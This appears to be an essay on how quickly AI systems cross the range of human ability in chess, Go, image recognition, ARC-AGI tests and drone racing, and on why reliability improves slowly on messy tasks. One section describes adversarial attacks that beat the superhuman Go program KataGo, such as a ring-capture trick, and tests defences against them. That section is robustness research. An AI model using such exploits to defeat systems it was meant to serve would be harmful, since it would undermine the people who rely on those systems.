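The groups tested their programs on different photographs, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, for most of twenty years, researchers seem to have reduced one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A program can miss fewer cases simply by flagging more photographs, and judged on missed cases alone, machines would have seemed superhuman in 1996. Google's program was the first to do about as well as specialists on both kinds of error.

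Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans. The algorithms caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders. Some may have been worse than Google's algorithm, but patients, cameras and diagnostic standards also differ between studies, so a program that matches specialists on one set of photographs may not match them at another hospital. Chess programs don't face this variation, because the board is the same everywhere.

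In these records, machines usually took decades to cross the full range of human ability. Progress didn't obviously slow within that range, except in the medical case. Programs kept improving after they passed the best human in chess and Go. In draughts they reached perfect play, after which a program can only get better at exploiting weaker opponents' mistakes.

### Why the crossing might take so long

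Alexander found both Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's data convincing, and he considered several ways to reconcile them. Grace's mutation theory did not satisfy him. He thought mutations might explain why people differ, but the gap between a mouse and the average person still seemed immeasurably greater than the gap between the average person and Einstein, so it remained odd that machines spend decades crossing the smaller one. The theory is also hard to test against the table. It implies that human variation is a poor guide to how hard the engineering will be, which is compatible with a crossing of either three years or forty-nine.

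A later essay, *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, accepts the explanation based on mutations and also distinguishes the ability to learn from the competence a person already has. Magnus Carlsen has played chess for several hours a day since he was five, so much of the gap between him and a beginner comes from practice, and an 800-rated player may be extremely clever. On this view, Yudkowsky was talking about the ability to learn and Grace was measuring competence, so both could be right. AlphaGo matched Lee Sedol's competence, but it needed a hundred million games to do so, while he has played perhaps 50,000 in his life. It therefore learned about two thousand times less from each game.

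The distinction seems right, and it explains much of why the range in chess is so wide. The essay's further claim, that people differ rather little in how fast they learn, is less certain. A forum post, *discussion how broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, cites a psychology paper from the 1960s in which chimpanzees needed 1,310 trials to learn a task, children aged four to six needed 760, and the best humans needed 138. The gap between the children and the best humans (622 trials) is about as large as the gap between the chimpanzees and the children (550). But the children needed 5.5 times as many trials as the best humans, while the chimpanzees needed only 1.7 times as many as the children. This is one old study, and small children are a poor stand-in for slow adults, but it doesn't suggest that the human range is tiny.

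Alexander's second explanation was that brains are not built for chess. He imagined a girl whose powerful computer is locked so that it only runs Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks in the game, and it does only a couple of operations per second even though the computer itself is much faster. People may play chess in a similarly indirect way, with strong players somehow using more of the brain's computing power. If so, people should vary enormously at chess and mental arithmetic but much less at things like seeing, which brains evolved to do.

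The crossing times fit this explanation better than Alexander's verdict suggests. Chess programs spent almost no time below the human range and 49 years inside it. By AI Impacts' count, image recognition programs spent more than 14 years below the level of an untrained person and only three getting from there to the level of a trained annotator. You would expect this pattern if everybody is good at seeing and nearly everybody is bad at chess. Two problems with the image recognition figures weaken this evidence. The annotator was not the best possible human, so the measured range is probably too narrow, and the 14 years start with a 1998 program that was not tested on ImageNet.

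Alexander himself rejected the explanation because of self-driving cars. Driving uses the brain's native abilities if anything does, yet self-driving cars in 2017 seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. But his examples of bad drivers were a drunk and an untrained child. Alcohol and lack of training would widen the range of ability on any task, so these examples are weak evidence about whether the brain is suited to driving.

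Arithmetic is a bigger difficulty for the idea that machines take decades to cross the human range because it is wide. Some people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads, while a few prodigies multiply ten-digit ones. Yet *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) lists arithmetic among the few clear cases where machines went from subhuman to superhuman in years rather than decades. The width of the range can't be the whole explanation if the machine's method improves fast enough. One of Alexander's readers made this point about games. Old chess programs examined every sequence of moves to a certain depth, and because the number of sequences multiplies with each extra move, exponentially faster computers produced only a steady increase in depth. AlphaGo learned which moves to ignore, and its play improved suddenly. This difference in method accounts for both the slow decades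 and the sudden finish without relying on any claim about brains.

AlphaStar provided a rough test of the third explanation, that machines are far above people in some sub-skills and far below in others. After its first wins, many observers complained that it had won because it controlled its armies faster and more accurately than any human could. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, judged the complaint mostly correct, though the comparison is harder than it looks. DeepMind then reduced this advantage by limiting the program to 22 actions every five seconds and making it move its view around the map as a human player must. AlphaStar still outperformed 99.8% of players, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*.

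The rest of its play was therefore very strong, but one player in 500 was still at its level or above. DeepMind had also changed the training, so this wasn't a clean comparison. A total score for the unrestricted program would have combined superhuman execution with judgement that was excellent but not superhuman. Chess programs were uneven too, though less so, and for years after 1997 people could still find "anti-computer" strategies that exploited their weaknesses. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues more generally that a system's odd mistakes don't rule out outstanding intelligence, and that excellence at one kind of task doesn't establish broad ability. Uneven skills can explain why a machine stays within the human range for a long time, but only where its strengths can't make up for its weaknesses. In chess they evidently could, because the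 programs' ratings kept rising.

Alexander ended up leaning towards a fourth idea, that Hofstadter was right and the human range is immense. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on a universal scale of intelligence, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that took five years to get from zero to the chimpanzee's score would, at the same pace, need another 45 to reach Einstein's, and would spend most of those years within the human range. His evidence was brain size. In a sample of 46 men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450, and the smallest was 550 cubic centimetres larger than the largest chimpanzee brain. By one measure of brain size relative to body size, mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5, so the step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee in absolute terms (5 points against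 2) but smaller as a ratio (threefold against fivefold).

He admitted that brain size is a very weak proxy. He also pointed out an awkward consequence of the theory. If evolution produced so large a range so quickly, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, and an AI with such a design might not improve at a steady pace.

### Which crossings get recorded

One of Alexander's readers pointed out that people only stage contests when both sides have a chance, and this applies to the crossing times as well. A task gets a long record of matches between people and machines if the two stay close for a long time, whereas nobody kept annual ratings for calculators. Grace similarly cautioned that the cases she knew most about were board games and that she had not looked properly into arithmetic or Texas hold 'em poker.

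That bias makes crossings look slower than they typically are, but another makes them look faster. A crossing's length can be measured only once it has finished. Her original list included robots that handle objects, which were then in the clumsy part of the human range. One roboticist estimated that twenty years of progress in grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level. The table of completed crossings leaves out that case and every other task on which machines were still far behind in 2020. The tasks it includes were hard enough to be interesting but easy enough for machines to finish crossing the human range, so their average crossing time would be a poor forecast for a new task.

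### Whether crossings have become faster

AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, the index to these pages, has not changed since October 2022, so evidence on more recent crossings has to come from other sources. The ARC-AGI tests are useful here because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, tests people as well as machines. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids being transformed and has to work out the rule. Human test-takers averaged 60%. AI systems rose from about 3% in May 2025 to more than 90% by July 2026, passing the human average within 14 months.

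*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test made up of game-like, turn-based environments. The player gets no instructions and must find out by experiment what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the environments. The best AI score at the launch in March 2026 was about 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% and 0.18% for two other leading models. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

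ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives Astra a second score, 99.9%. The difference is partly due to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With the standard harness, which is the fair basis for comparing models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions so that Astra can reuse earlier work. Evidently, some of Astra's apparent lack of ability with the standard harness was due to limited memory. The other harness also cost less to run, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

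The ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an even earlier perfect score, from July 2026, by a system called Tycho. But Tycho played the public demonstration games, which its developers could study beforehand, while Astra's scores come from a set that the organisers keep mostly private.

The percentages are easy to misread, because they are not shares of puzzles solved. In *ARC-AGI-3*, a forum thread that lairv started, a commenter passed on a critic's account of the scoring. The comparator is the person who needed the second-fewest actions on a first attempt, and the score is the square of the machine's efficiency relative to that person:

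$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{\text{actions by the human comparator}}{\text{actions by the machine}}\right)^2$$

A machine that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%, even though it solved the puzzle. If a system finished every level at the same efficiency, a score of 0.5% would mean it took about 14 times as many actions as the person, and 62.7% would mean about 26% more. But a low score probably reflects a mixture of slow solutions and failures. Either way, the improvement is very large, though the 0.5% score may have understated what the early models could do.

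If the critic describes it correctly, this baseline is also much harder to match than the average person's performance. It uses nearly the best human performance on each environment, which is close to Cunningham's super-strong grade. A person picked at random would usually need more actions than the second-best player, and so would also score below 100%. Astra's 62.7% therefore doesn't show that it is worse than the average human at these games. Without the distribution of human scores, nobody can say when Astra entered the human range or how much of that range it has left to cross.

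Six months is still very short compared with the decades in the table, and scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, have risen about as abruptly. But these periods are measured from different starting points. AI Impacts timed chess from the first program that could play a whole game. ARC Prize starts timing when it publishes a test, which it designs around tasks that people can do and current AI systems can't. By then the field has decades of work behind it. Go also took six months when timed in the same way, from the last point at which machines were clearly inferior.

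One general-purpose model now improves at many tasks together, which does seem new. In 2015 Grace doubted that generality would speed up progress through the human range. She argued that if an AI is a bundle of narrow skills, each moving gradually through the range at a different time, its overall performance should also improve gradually. She allowed that general AI might differ, for instance if it depended more on better algorithms and more training data, or if it gained more than chess programs do from each doubling of computing power. ARC-AGI-3 gives some support to that exception, because players have to learn each game as they play and cannot rely on a skill someone has built for it. But a single family of tests is weak evidence for a general speed-up, especially when developers know what kind of puzzle to expect.

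The tests also resemble chess more than driving. The games are new to the player, but each has fixed rules and a goal that a computer can score, and nothing happens until the player moves. A wrong move uses up an extra action. The eye-disease programs had to work across different patients, cameras and standards of diagnosis, and their errors could lead to someone losing their sight.

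## Rule-bound tasks: how more computing becomes skill beyond the best humans

Chess programs kept gaining rating points at about the same pace after they passed the best human. In rule-bound tasks like chess, programmers have found ways to turn extra computing into extra skill without a stronger human player for the program to learn from.

### Four properties

A fully rule-bound task has four properties:

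- Known rules: a programmer can write down every legal move and exactly what it does.
- A closed set of situations: nothing can happen that the rules don't cover. The set may still be enormous. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, gives about 10<sup>47</sup> positions for chess and 10<sup>71</sup> for shogi, or Japanese chess.
- A cheap and exact simulator: a computer can run the whole task internally, and the copy behaves just like the original.
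- An automatic score: a computer can work out who has won.

Known rules let a program work out the consequences of a move before playing it. A closed set of situations means that lessons from practice still apply in a real match, since no new kind of piece will appear on the board. The simulator lets a program gain more experience from more computing, because a machine that runs twice as fast plays twice as many practice games. The score lets a program improve without a teacher, because a move that leads to a win counts in its favour even if no grandmaster understands it.

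If a task lacks even one of these properties, more computing may not lead to more skill. A computer can write a million jokes overnight, but it has no automatic way to tell which are funny. Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* similarly cautions that Go is a tightly constrained game in which the program could learn from accurate simulations of millions of games.

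### Searching ahead

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mainly on looking ahead. A program of this kind chooses a move as follows:

1. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on to a certain depth. The result is a branching diagram called a game tree.
2. It scores the position at the end of each branch with a formula that adds up points for pieces, the safety of the king and other features.
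3. It works backwards. Where the opponent is to move, it assumes the reply that is worst for itself. Where it is to move, it takes the best option.
4. It plays the move with the highest resulting score.

Suppose move A allows two replies, which lead to scores of +3 and −5, while the replies to move B lead to +1 and 0. A good opponent would answer A with the reply worth −5, so the program plays B. If the program has already found that B is worth 0 and then finds the reply worth −5, it can drop A without examining any other reply. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, can at best reduce the number of positions the program must examine to roughly the square root of the full number.

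Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov about two (Schaeffer, 2001, *A Gamut of Games*). In three minutes, the program could examine 36 billion positions. If every position offers 30 moves, that is enough to look seven moves ahead without pruning (counting each side's moves separately) and about fourteen with perfect pruning. KQED, a public broadcaster, says such a program becomes formidable when it looks 10 to 15 moves ahead. Even with perfect pruning, each further move of depth multiplies the number of positions to examine by about 5.5, so doubling the speed adds only about 0.4 of a move.

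This procedure uses human skill in its scoring formula, which grandmasters helped write. But the program can play better than the people who wrote the formula, because it applies the formula to billions of positions they would never have time to consider.

### Learning from self-play

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero removed the human formula as well. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a more general version that learned chess, shogi and Go. It uses a neural network, a large adjustable formula, which takes in a position and gives two outputs: a probability for each legal move (**p**) and a prediction of the final result (*v*). The network starts with random settings, and training repeats the following steps:

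1. Before each move of a practice game, the program searches ahead. It spends more of the search on moves that the network rates highly and on branches that turn out well.
2. The share of the search that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities (**π**), and the program picks its move from these. It plays both sides in this way.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result (*z*): 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
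4. The program adjusts the network's settings (θ) to make the following quantity smaller, and then plays more games with the adjusted network.

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The second is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search ranked highly. The last term discourages extreme settings, and the constant *c* determines how strongly.

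Search usually improves on the network's first guess because it checks what happens next. Once the network has learned to make the search's choices immediately, a new search starts from better guesses and finds even better moves. In self-play the opponent is the same program, so it improves at the same time and the program never runs out of opponents of its own strength. No term in the formula refers to human play, so training continues in the same way when the program passes human level.

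AlphaGo Zero's training record shows no sign of a barrier near the level of the best humans. The program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and took 36 hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. DeepMind (2017) reports that it then beat that version by 100 games to 0. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives the version that beat Lee a rating of 3,739 and AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185 after 40 days of training. If we take the ratings literally, the older program would win about one game in 4,100. A comparison network trained on human games was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network was playing better after about a day.

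AlphaZero took even less time. Silver and colleagues report that it needed four hours to pass Stockfish at chess, under two to pass the champion program Elmo at shogi, and eight to pass the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol at Go. These times are short partly because 5,000 specialised chips were generating the practice games. One chip would need more than two years to do what 5,000 did in four hours.

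The gain in playing strength was also smaller than the publicity suggested, at least in chess. AlphaZero won 28 of its 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72, a lead of 100 rating points. Against the shogi program Elmo it scored 91%, a lead of about 400 points. Top chess programs draw most of their games, which compresses the differences between their ratings. Still, the most impressive part of the chess result was that AlphaZero had learned everything from the rules, while Stockfish relied on decades of human work.

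### What a doubling of computing buys

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much extra computing improves skill. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of the board. Hex suits this experiment because the board can be any size. Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Another program, MoHex, can play perfectly on boards this small, so he could measure how far each network was from perfect play.

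Between random play and perfect play, every tenfold increase in training computing added about 500 Elo points, or about 150 per doubling, whatever the size of the board. As a rule of thumb, Jones says a player with twice as much computing wins about two thirds of its games. He noticed that the same odds would result if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computing and the highest number won. He treats this as a coincidence until somebody finds it in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes a similar relationship between computing and playing strength in two other simple games, Connect Four and Pentago.

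The best results at each level of computing rose smoothly until they levelled off at perfect play, without the jump Jones had wondered about seeing when a network discovered some key insight. Each step up in board size multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by about seven. These results support the premise that more computing keeps producing more skill, but only until play is perfect. A program can reach that limit quickly on a small board. Jones's program needed less than three hours on a single graphics card to play almost perfectly on the 9×9 board.

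Older chess programs improved much less with each doubling of hardware, by 30 to 60 points according to Grace. We can use this figure to check the traditional argument from Moore's law. The human range in chess spans 2,082 points, from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen, so crossing it on hardware alone would take 35 to 69 doublings. At one doubling every 18 to 24 months, that is 52 to 139 years.

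The real crossing took about 49 years. Moore's law would have provided 25 to 33 doublings in that time, worth between 735 and 1,960 of the roughly 2,100 points that programs gained. The rest, anywhere from a small part of the gain to most of it, must have come from larger machines and better programs. Deep Blue used 480 specialised chess chips at once. Schaeffer lists improvements to search that don't come from raw speed, such as storing the analysis of a position in case another order of moves leads to it, and looking at the most promising moves first so that pruning removes more. The estimate is rough because a doubling probably isn't worth the same number of points to a beginner-level program as to a champion.

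The same arithmetic gives the time a program needs to go from level with the best human to 400 points ahead:

| Points per doubling | One doubling every | Points per year | Years to lead by 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (older chess programs, low estimate) | 24 months | 15 | 27 |
| 60 (older chess programs, high estimate) | 18 months | 40 | 10 |
| 150 (self-play in Hex) | 18 months | 100 | 4 |
| 150 (self-play in Hex) | 6 months | 300 | 1.3 |

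The last row uses Shah and colleagues' figure of fourfold yearly growth in the computing used for the largest training runs. It assumes that more computing would improve play in another game as much as it does in Hex, and that play in that game can still improve, neither of which is certain. The rows also mix faster hardware during play with extra computing during training, but Jones found that ten times more training can replace about fifteen times more search during play.

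So Moore's law alone doesn't support Kling's "few years", even in chess. Based on the figures for traditional programs, faster chips alone would take at least a decade to give programs a decisive lead over the best humans. A quicker lead requires either a method that gains more from each doubling of computing power or spending that grows much faster than chips improve. AlphaZero's method had some of that advantage, since its rating rose faster than Stockfish's when both programs got more time per move.

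Grace suggests that brains may also gain more from extra hardware than old chess programs did. People with larger brains tend to be slightly more intelligent, and from this she estimates that doubling a brain's size would add about 300 Elo points. She calls the calculation very rough, and it relies on someone else's unjustified guess about how intelligence affects chess skill. If it were even half right, the slow progress of early chess programs would be a poor guide to the progress of machines that work more like brains.

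### Poker and StarCraft

Poker has fixed rules, but the kind of search that Deep Blue used doesn't work for it. Players can't see each other's cards, so they don't know exactly which position they are in. The right bet with one hand also depends on how the player bets with other hands. Someone who bets heavily only with good cards gives those cards away, so a strong player has to bluff at unpredictable times.

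Even so, poker has all four properties. The rules are fixed, the deck is closed, a computer can deal itself billions of hands, and the score is counted in chips. The learning method is different. In counterfactual regret minimisation, a program plays against itself, works out how much better it would have done with each alternative choice, and then makes the better choices more often. In a two-player game, its average behaviour approaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that this approach has beaten professional poker players. They also cite a related method for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces whose game tree is 10<sup>175</sup> times larger than Go's.

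StarCraft requires players to act quickly as well as cope with hidden information, but a program can practise in the game itself, so the simulation is exact. Strategies can go in circles during training, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that practises only against its latest version may learn to beat its current strategy and forget how to beat earlier ones. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar against a league of different versions. Hidden information seems to increase the computing needed to learn a task without making the task messy.

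### Racing drones

In drone racing, pilots steer a small drone through a series of gates at speeds that can reach 100 km/h or more, wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. The rules are simple, and performance is measured by time. The gates don't move, so the set of possible situations is nearly closed. But no simulator exactly reproduces the air and motors of a real race. Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* similarly contrasts drone racing with earlier victories on the machines' "home turf" of simulated and structured environments.

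Autonomous racing drones caught up with human pilots quickly. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that top speeds in one series of competitions rose from 0.6 metres per second in 2016 to 2.5 in 2019. The top speed in another 2019 competition was 9.2 metres per second, but human pilots were still faster on comparable tracks. In 2022 the University of Zurich's drone Swift beat champion pilots on an indoor track, reaching about 22 metres per second. Its training relied on a motion-capture system, which uses external sensors to measure a drone's exact position.

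Bahnam and colleagues built a drone that used only one camera and onboard motion sensors, and entered it in a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. They trained its controller by reinforcement learning in simulation. To allow for the simulator's errors, they varied the simulated drone's motors, drag and other characteristics, often by 40% or 50%, so that the controller had to handle many variations of the drone and the real one behaved like another of them.

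Real completion times closely matched the simulated ones, but simulated crash rates were a poor guide to real ones because the simulator left out errors in estimating the drone's position from camera images. The team trained several controllers, and the faster ones were less reliable. The most reliable one took about 23 seconds to fly two laps and completed 88% of its 43 flights. The controller that raced in the semi-final and final could fly two laps in under 17 seconds.

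The drone won the knockout tournament against three human world champions. Its best time there was 16.59 seconds, and the next-fastest entrant's was 19.14. But crashes helped it a lot. None of its three human opponents recorded a finishing time against it, and the drone didn't record one in the final either. People and AI drones each failed to record a time in three of the five published heats between them.

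Later results were closer. *On Your Own* (2025), from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, reports that a human pilot flew a lap in 5.04 seconds, while the institute's drone took 5.60. *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), the organisers' press release published by ITWeb, reports that the institute's racing team set the fastest autonomous lap at the next championship, in January 2026, but narrowly lost the final to the South Korean pilot MinChan Kim.

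MinChan Kim and an AI drone were tied 4–4 in a best-of-nine final when the drone hit a gate in the last race and couldn't recover. In Khaleej Times' Arabic report *With Human Intelligence and Persistence, MinChan Kim Defeats Autonomous Drones in Abu Dhabi*, a researcher on the losing team says that the drone's inability to recover made the difference, since Kim had also fallen but carried on. She adds that unfamiliar lighting can confuse the drone's camera and that turbulence from a nearby drone can make it lose control. In a race between four AI drones earlier that day, only one completed the course cleanly.

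AI drones are at least as fast as champions, but their advantage is much less secure than that of chess programs. Their remaining problems mostly come from things the simulator leaves out. Autonomous full-size racing cars were further behind. In 2024 the best one in Abu Dhabi was 10 seconds slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat, though *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports a drastic improvement the following season.

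### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

Go has all four properties, and the best Go programs are far stronger than any person in ordinary play. They also have a weakness that most amateurs don't. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found it by training programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

Their attacker learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than against itself. It could query the copy about any position but couldn't see its internal settings. The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, the attack lost all 1,000 test games.

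Another round of training produced a better attacker, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo playing at a strength well above the best humans, though its training used only 14% as much computing as KataGo's. It is not good at Go in general and loses to human amateurs.

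People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that handicap would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. This stopped the original attacker, but further training produced one that won 47% of games. Tseng and colleagues then tested this defence and two others more thoroughly. In the table, the search column gives the number of positions KataGo or its replacement examined before each move:

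| Defence | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice from known attack positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from known attack positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of new attacks and new defences | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of new attacks and new defences | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

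The rows in the table involve different attackers, so they don't rank the defences precisely. The 91% came from a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and the other results came from versions of the ring attack. More search helps, but without a defence KataGo still lost most of its games when it examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

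Self-play may be responsible for the weakness. If a program and its practice opponent share a blind spot, the opponent never exploits it and the program never learns to correct it. Go has roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, so training covers almost none of them, even though a simulator can produce any of them. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause because changing the type of network didn't help, but they don't rule out a more general problem with neural networks.

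These results show that whether KataGo is "superhuman" depends on the test. In the Elo system, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C. But KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so no set of ratings can describe all three results. KataGo is superhuman in ordinary matches against the best professionals, but it fails one of the standards Tseng and colleagues propose, which is to avoid game-losing blunders that a human wouldn't make.

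The comparison is a little unfair to KataGo, because no human champion has faced an opponent who had practised millions of times against an exact, frozen copy of them. We don't know what weaknesses such an opponent would find. But a novice can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, whereas KataGo trained on many examples of it and still lost to a larger ring.

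## Messy tasks: why each further gain in reliability costs more

KataGo's developers had a perfect simulator and could generate millions of practice games, yet their program lost to a trick that its training had not covered. Developers of systems for messy tasks work under much worse conditions. New kinds of situation keep turning up, simulators are incomplete, feedback is slow or dangerous to collect, and success depends partly on unwritten conventions. These problems make it harder to turn more computing into more skill, and some of them get worse as a system improves.

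### What goes wrong without fixed rules

Driving has all four problems. *How to train a self-driving vehicle* points out that nobody can anticipate every situation a car might encounter, so engineers can't write the right response to each one in advance. Having the car learn from examples doesn't solve this, because engineers still need examples of situations they haven't thought of.

A simulator can supply some of those examples, but its other drivers have to behave like real ones. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a roundabout where one car is circulating and another is about to enter. If the simulated cars tend to keep further apart than real cars, they will collide less often, and a self-driving car will look safer in the simulator than it is on the road. A car that learned to drive there might also misjudge the gaps in real traffic, and more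 practice on a faster computer wouldn't correct that.

Feedback is also harder to get. A Go program can lose a million practice games for the price of some electricity, but developers can't let a car hit pedestrians to learn how to avoid them. They therefore learn a lot from near misses and from moments when a human driver takes over. A takeover is ambiguous evidence, because the driver may have prevented a crash or may have interrupted a manoeuvre that would have gone fine.

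Drivers also rely on unwritten conventions. A driver and a pedestrian often use a glance to settle who goes first. At some busy junctions, a clear gap rarely comes, so drivers edge forward until someone lets them in. How far they should edge forward differs between cities.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth drew a similar distinction for human intuition. In a "kind" learning environment, feedback is quick and accurate, and the situations people learn from resemble the ones they face later. In a "wicked" one, feedback is missing, late or misleading. One of his examples was a doctor in the early twentieth century who felt patients' tongues to predict which of them would develop typhoid. His predictions were usually right because he was spreading the disease with his hands, so each new case made him more confident but did not improve his diagnosis.

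Rule-bound tasks are kind and messy tasks are often wicked, but a messy task can also be kind. Weather forecasters face endlessly varied conditions, yet they find out the next day whether they were right.

Steve Newman, a software engineer, argues in Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* that people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them. Developers can't learn how a self-driving car handles windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane, and the car can't drive enough miles to meet a fire crew until it can deal with rubbish. Newman knew of nobody who had predicted that people would confuse self-driving cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. One driverless car entered a building site and stopped in wet concrete. As developers solve each problem they find another, so they seem to get only slightly closer to finishing.

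Newman's argument explains why people kept predicting self-driving cars too early, but it doesn't show that progress slowed. People raised their estimates of a task that had been that large all along. Sixteen years after a promising 2007 contest for driverless cars, Newman judged that they still weren't ready for general use. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in some cities, so the hidden part of the task was large but finite, at least there. His argument gives a reason to expect unknown obstacles on a messy task, but no way to estimate how many remain.

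### The long tail as a formula

A simple model shows how rare situations could slow progress. Suppose the *i*-th most common situation has a probability proportional to *i*<sup>−a</sup>, where *a* is greater than 1. The system handles any situation it has met once and fails in any it has never met. After *n* trials, it has probably met most situations with a probability above about 1/*n*, which are roughly the first *n*<sup>1/a</sup> on the list. The failure rate is the combined probability of everything further down:

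$$\text{failure rate} \;\propto \sum_{i > n^{1/a}} i^{-a} \;\propto\; \left(n^{1/a}\right)^{-(a-1)} = n^{-(1-1/a)}$$

*Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives the same result more rigorously.

If *a* is 2, the most common situation makes up 61% of all trials, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%. The system fails in about 6.9% of cases after 100 trials, 0.69% after 10,000 and 0.069% after a million. Each tenfold cut in failures therefore needs a hundredfold more experience. The cost depends heavily on how quickly the probabilities shrink:

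| Value of *a* | Failure rate falls as | Experience needed for a tenfold cut in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | *n*<sup>−1/3</sup> | 1,000 times as much |
| 2 | *n*<sup>−1/2</sup> | 100 times as much |
| 3 | *n*<sup>−2/3</sup> | 32 times as much |

If a task instead has a closed set of 1,000 equally common situations, the failure rate after *n* trials is about *e*<sup>−n/1000</sup>. Each tenfold cut therefore takes about 2,300 more trials, however low the rate already is.

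The model is only an illustration, and it relies mainly on the assumption that the system learns each situation separately. That assumption fails in Go. Most mid-game positions are new to a Go program, so a program that could handle only positions it had seen before would play badly. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman because what it learned from one position carried over to others. Similarly, a self-driving car that has learned to steer around a sofa in the road may be able to steer around a mattress without having encountered one before.

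Another assumption is that situations turn up in practice as often as they do in real life. With a good simulator, engineers can stage situations instead of waiting for them. Staging each of the first 1,000 situations once takes 1,000 trials, whereas waiting for them to occur naturally takes about a million when *a* is 2. A tenfold cut in failures then takes ten times as much practice instead of a hundred times as much. But a simulator doesn't help with situations that engineers don't think to stage, such as the traffic cones.

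The model is also too optimistic in one respect, because encountering a situation once may not be enough to learn to handle it. KataGo, for example, kept losing to the ring attack after first encountering it.

*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies how more sophisticated neural networks learn from artificial data generated by nested rules, some much rarer than others. When a network has to sort examples into categories, its error falls at the same slow rate as in the memorising model. A learner can't work out the rare rules in these data from the common ones, so being able to generalise doesn't stop the long tail of rare rules from slowing it down. Whether a long tail slows learning therefore depends on the task as well as the learner.

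When the network instead has to predict the next item in a sequence, its error rate falls slowly for a different reason. More data gradually let it detect relationships between items that are further apart. A slowly falling error rate therefore doesn't by itself show that rare situations are the cause.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, the main annotator in the ImageNet comparison, later worked at Tesla for about five years. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel that improving a self-driving car is "a march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and a system that works 99% of the time has two. He thinks every nine takes the same amount of work.

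The claim that every nine takes equal work is milder than the long-tail model's. If it is right, the failure rate keeps falling tenfold at regular intervals as long as the work continues, and later progress looks slow only when measured by accuracy. People are also likely to see a demonstration of a system at the first nine, or 90% reliability, and conclude that it is nearly finished.

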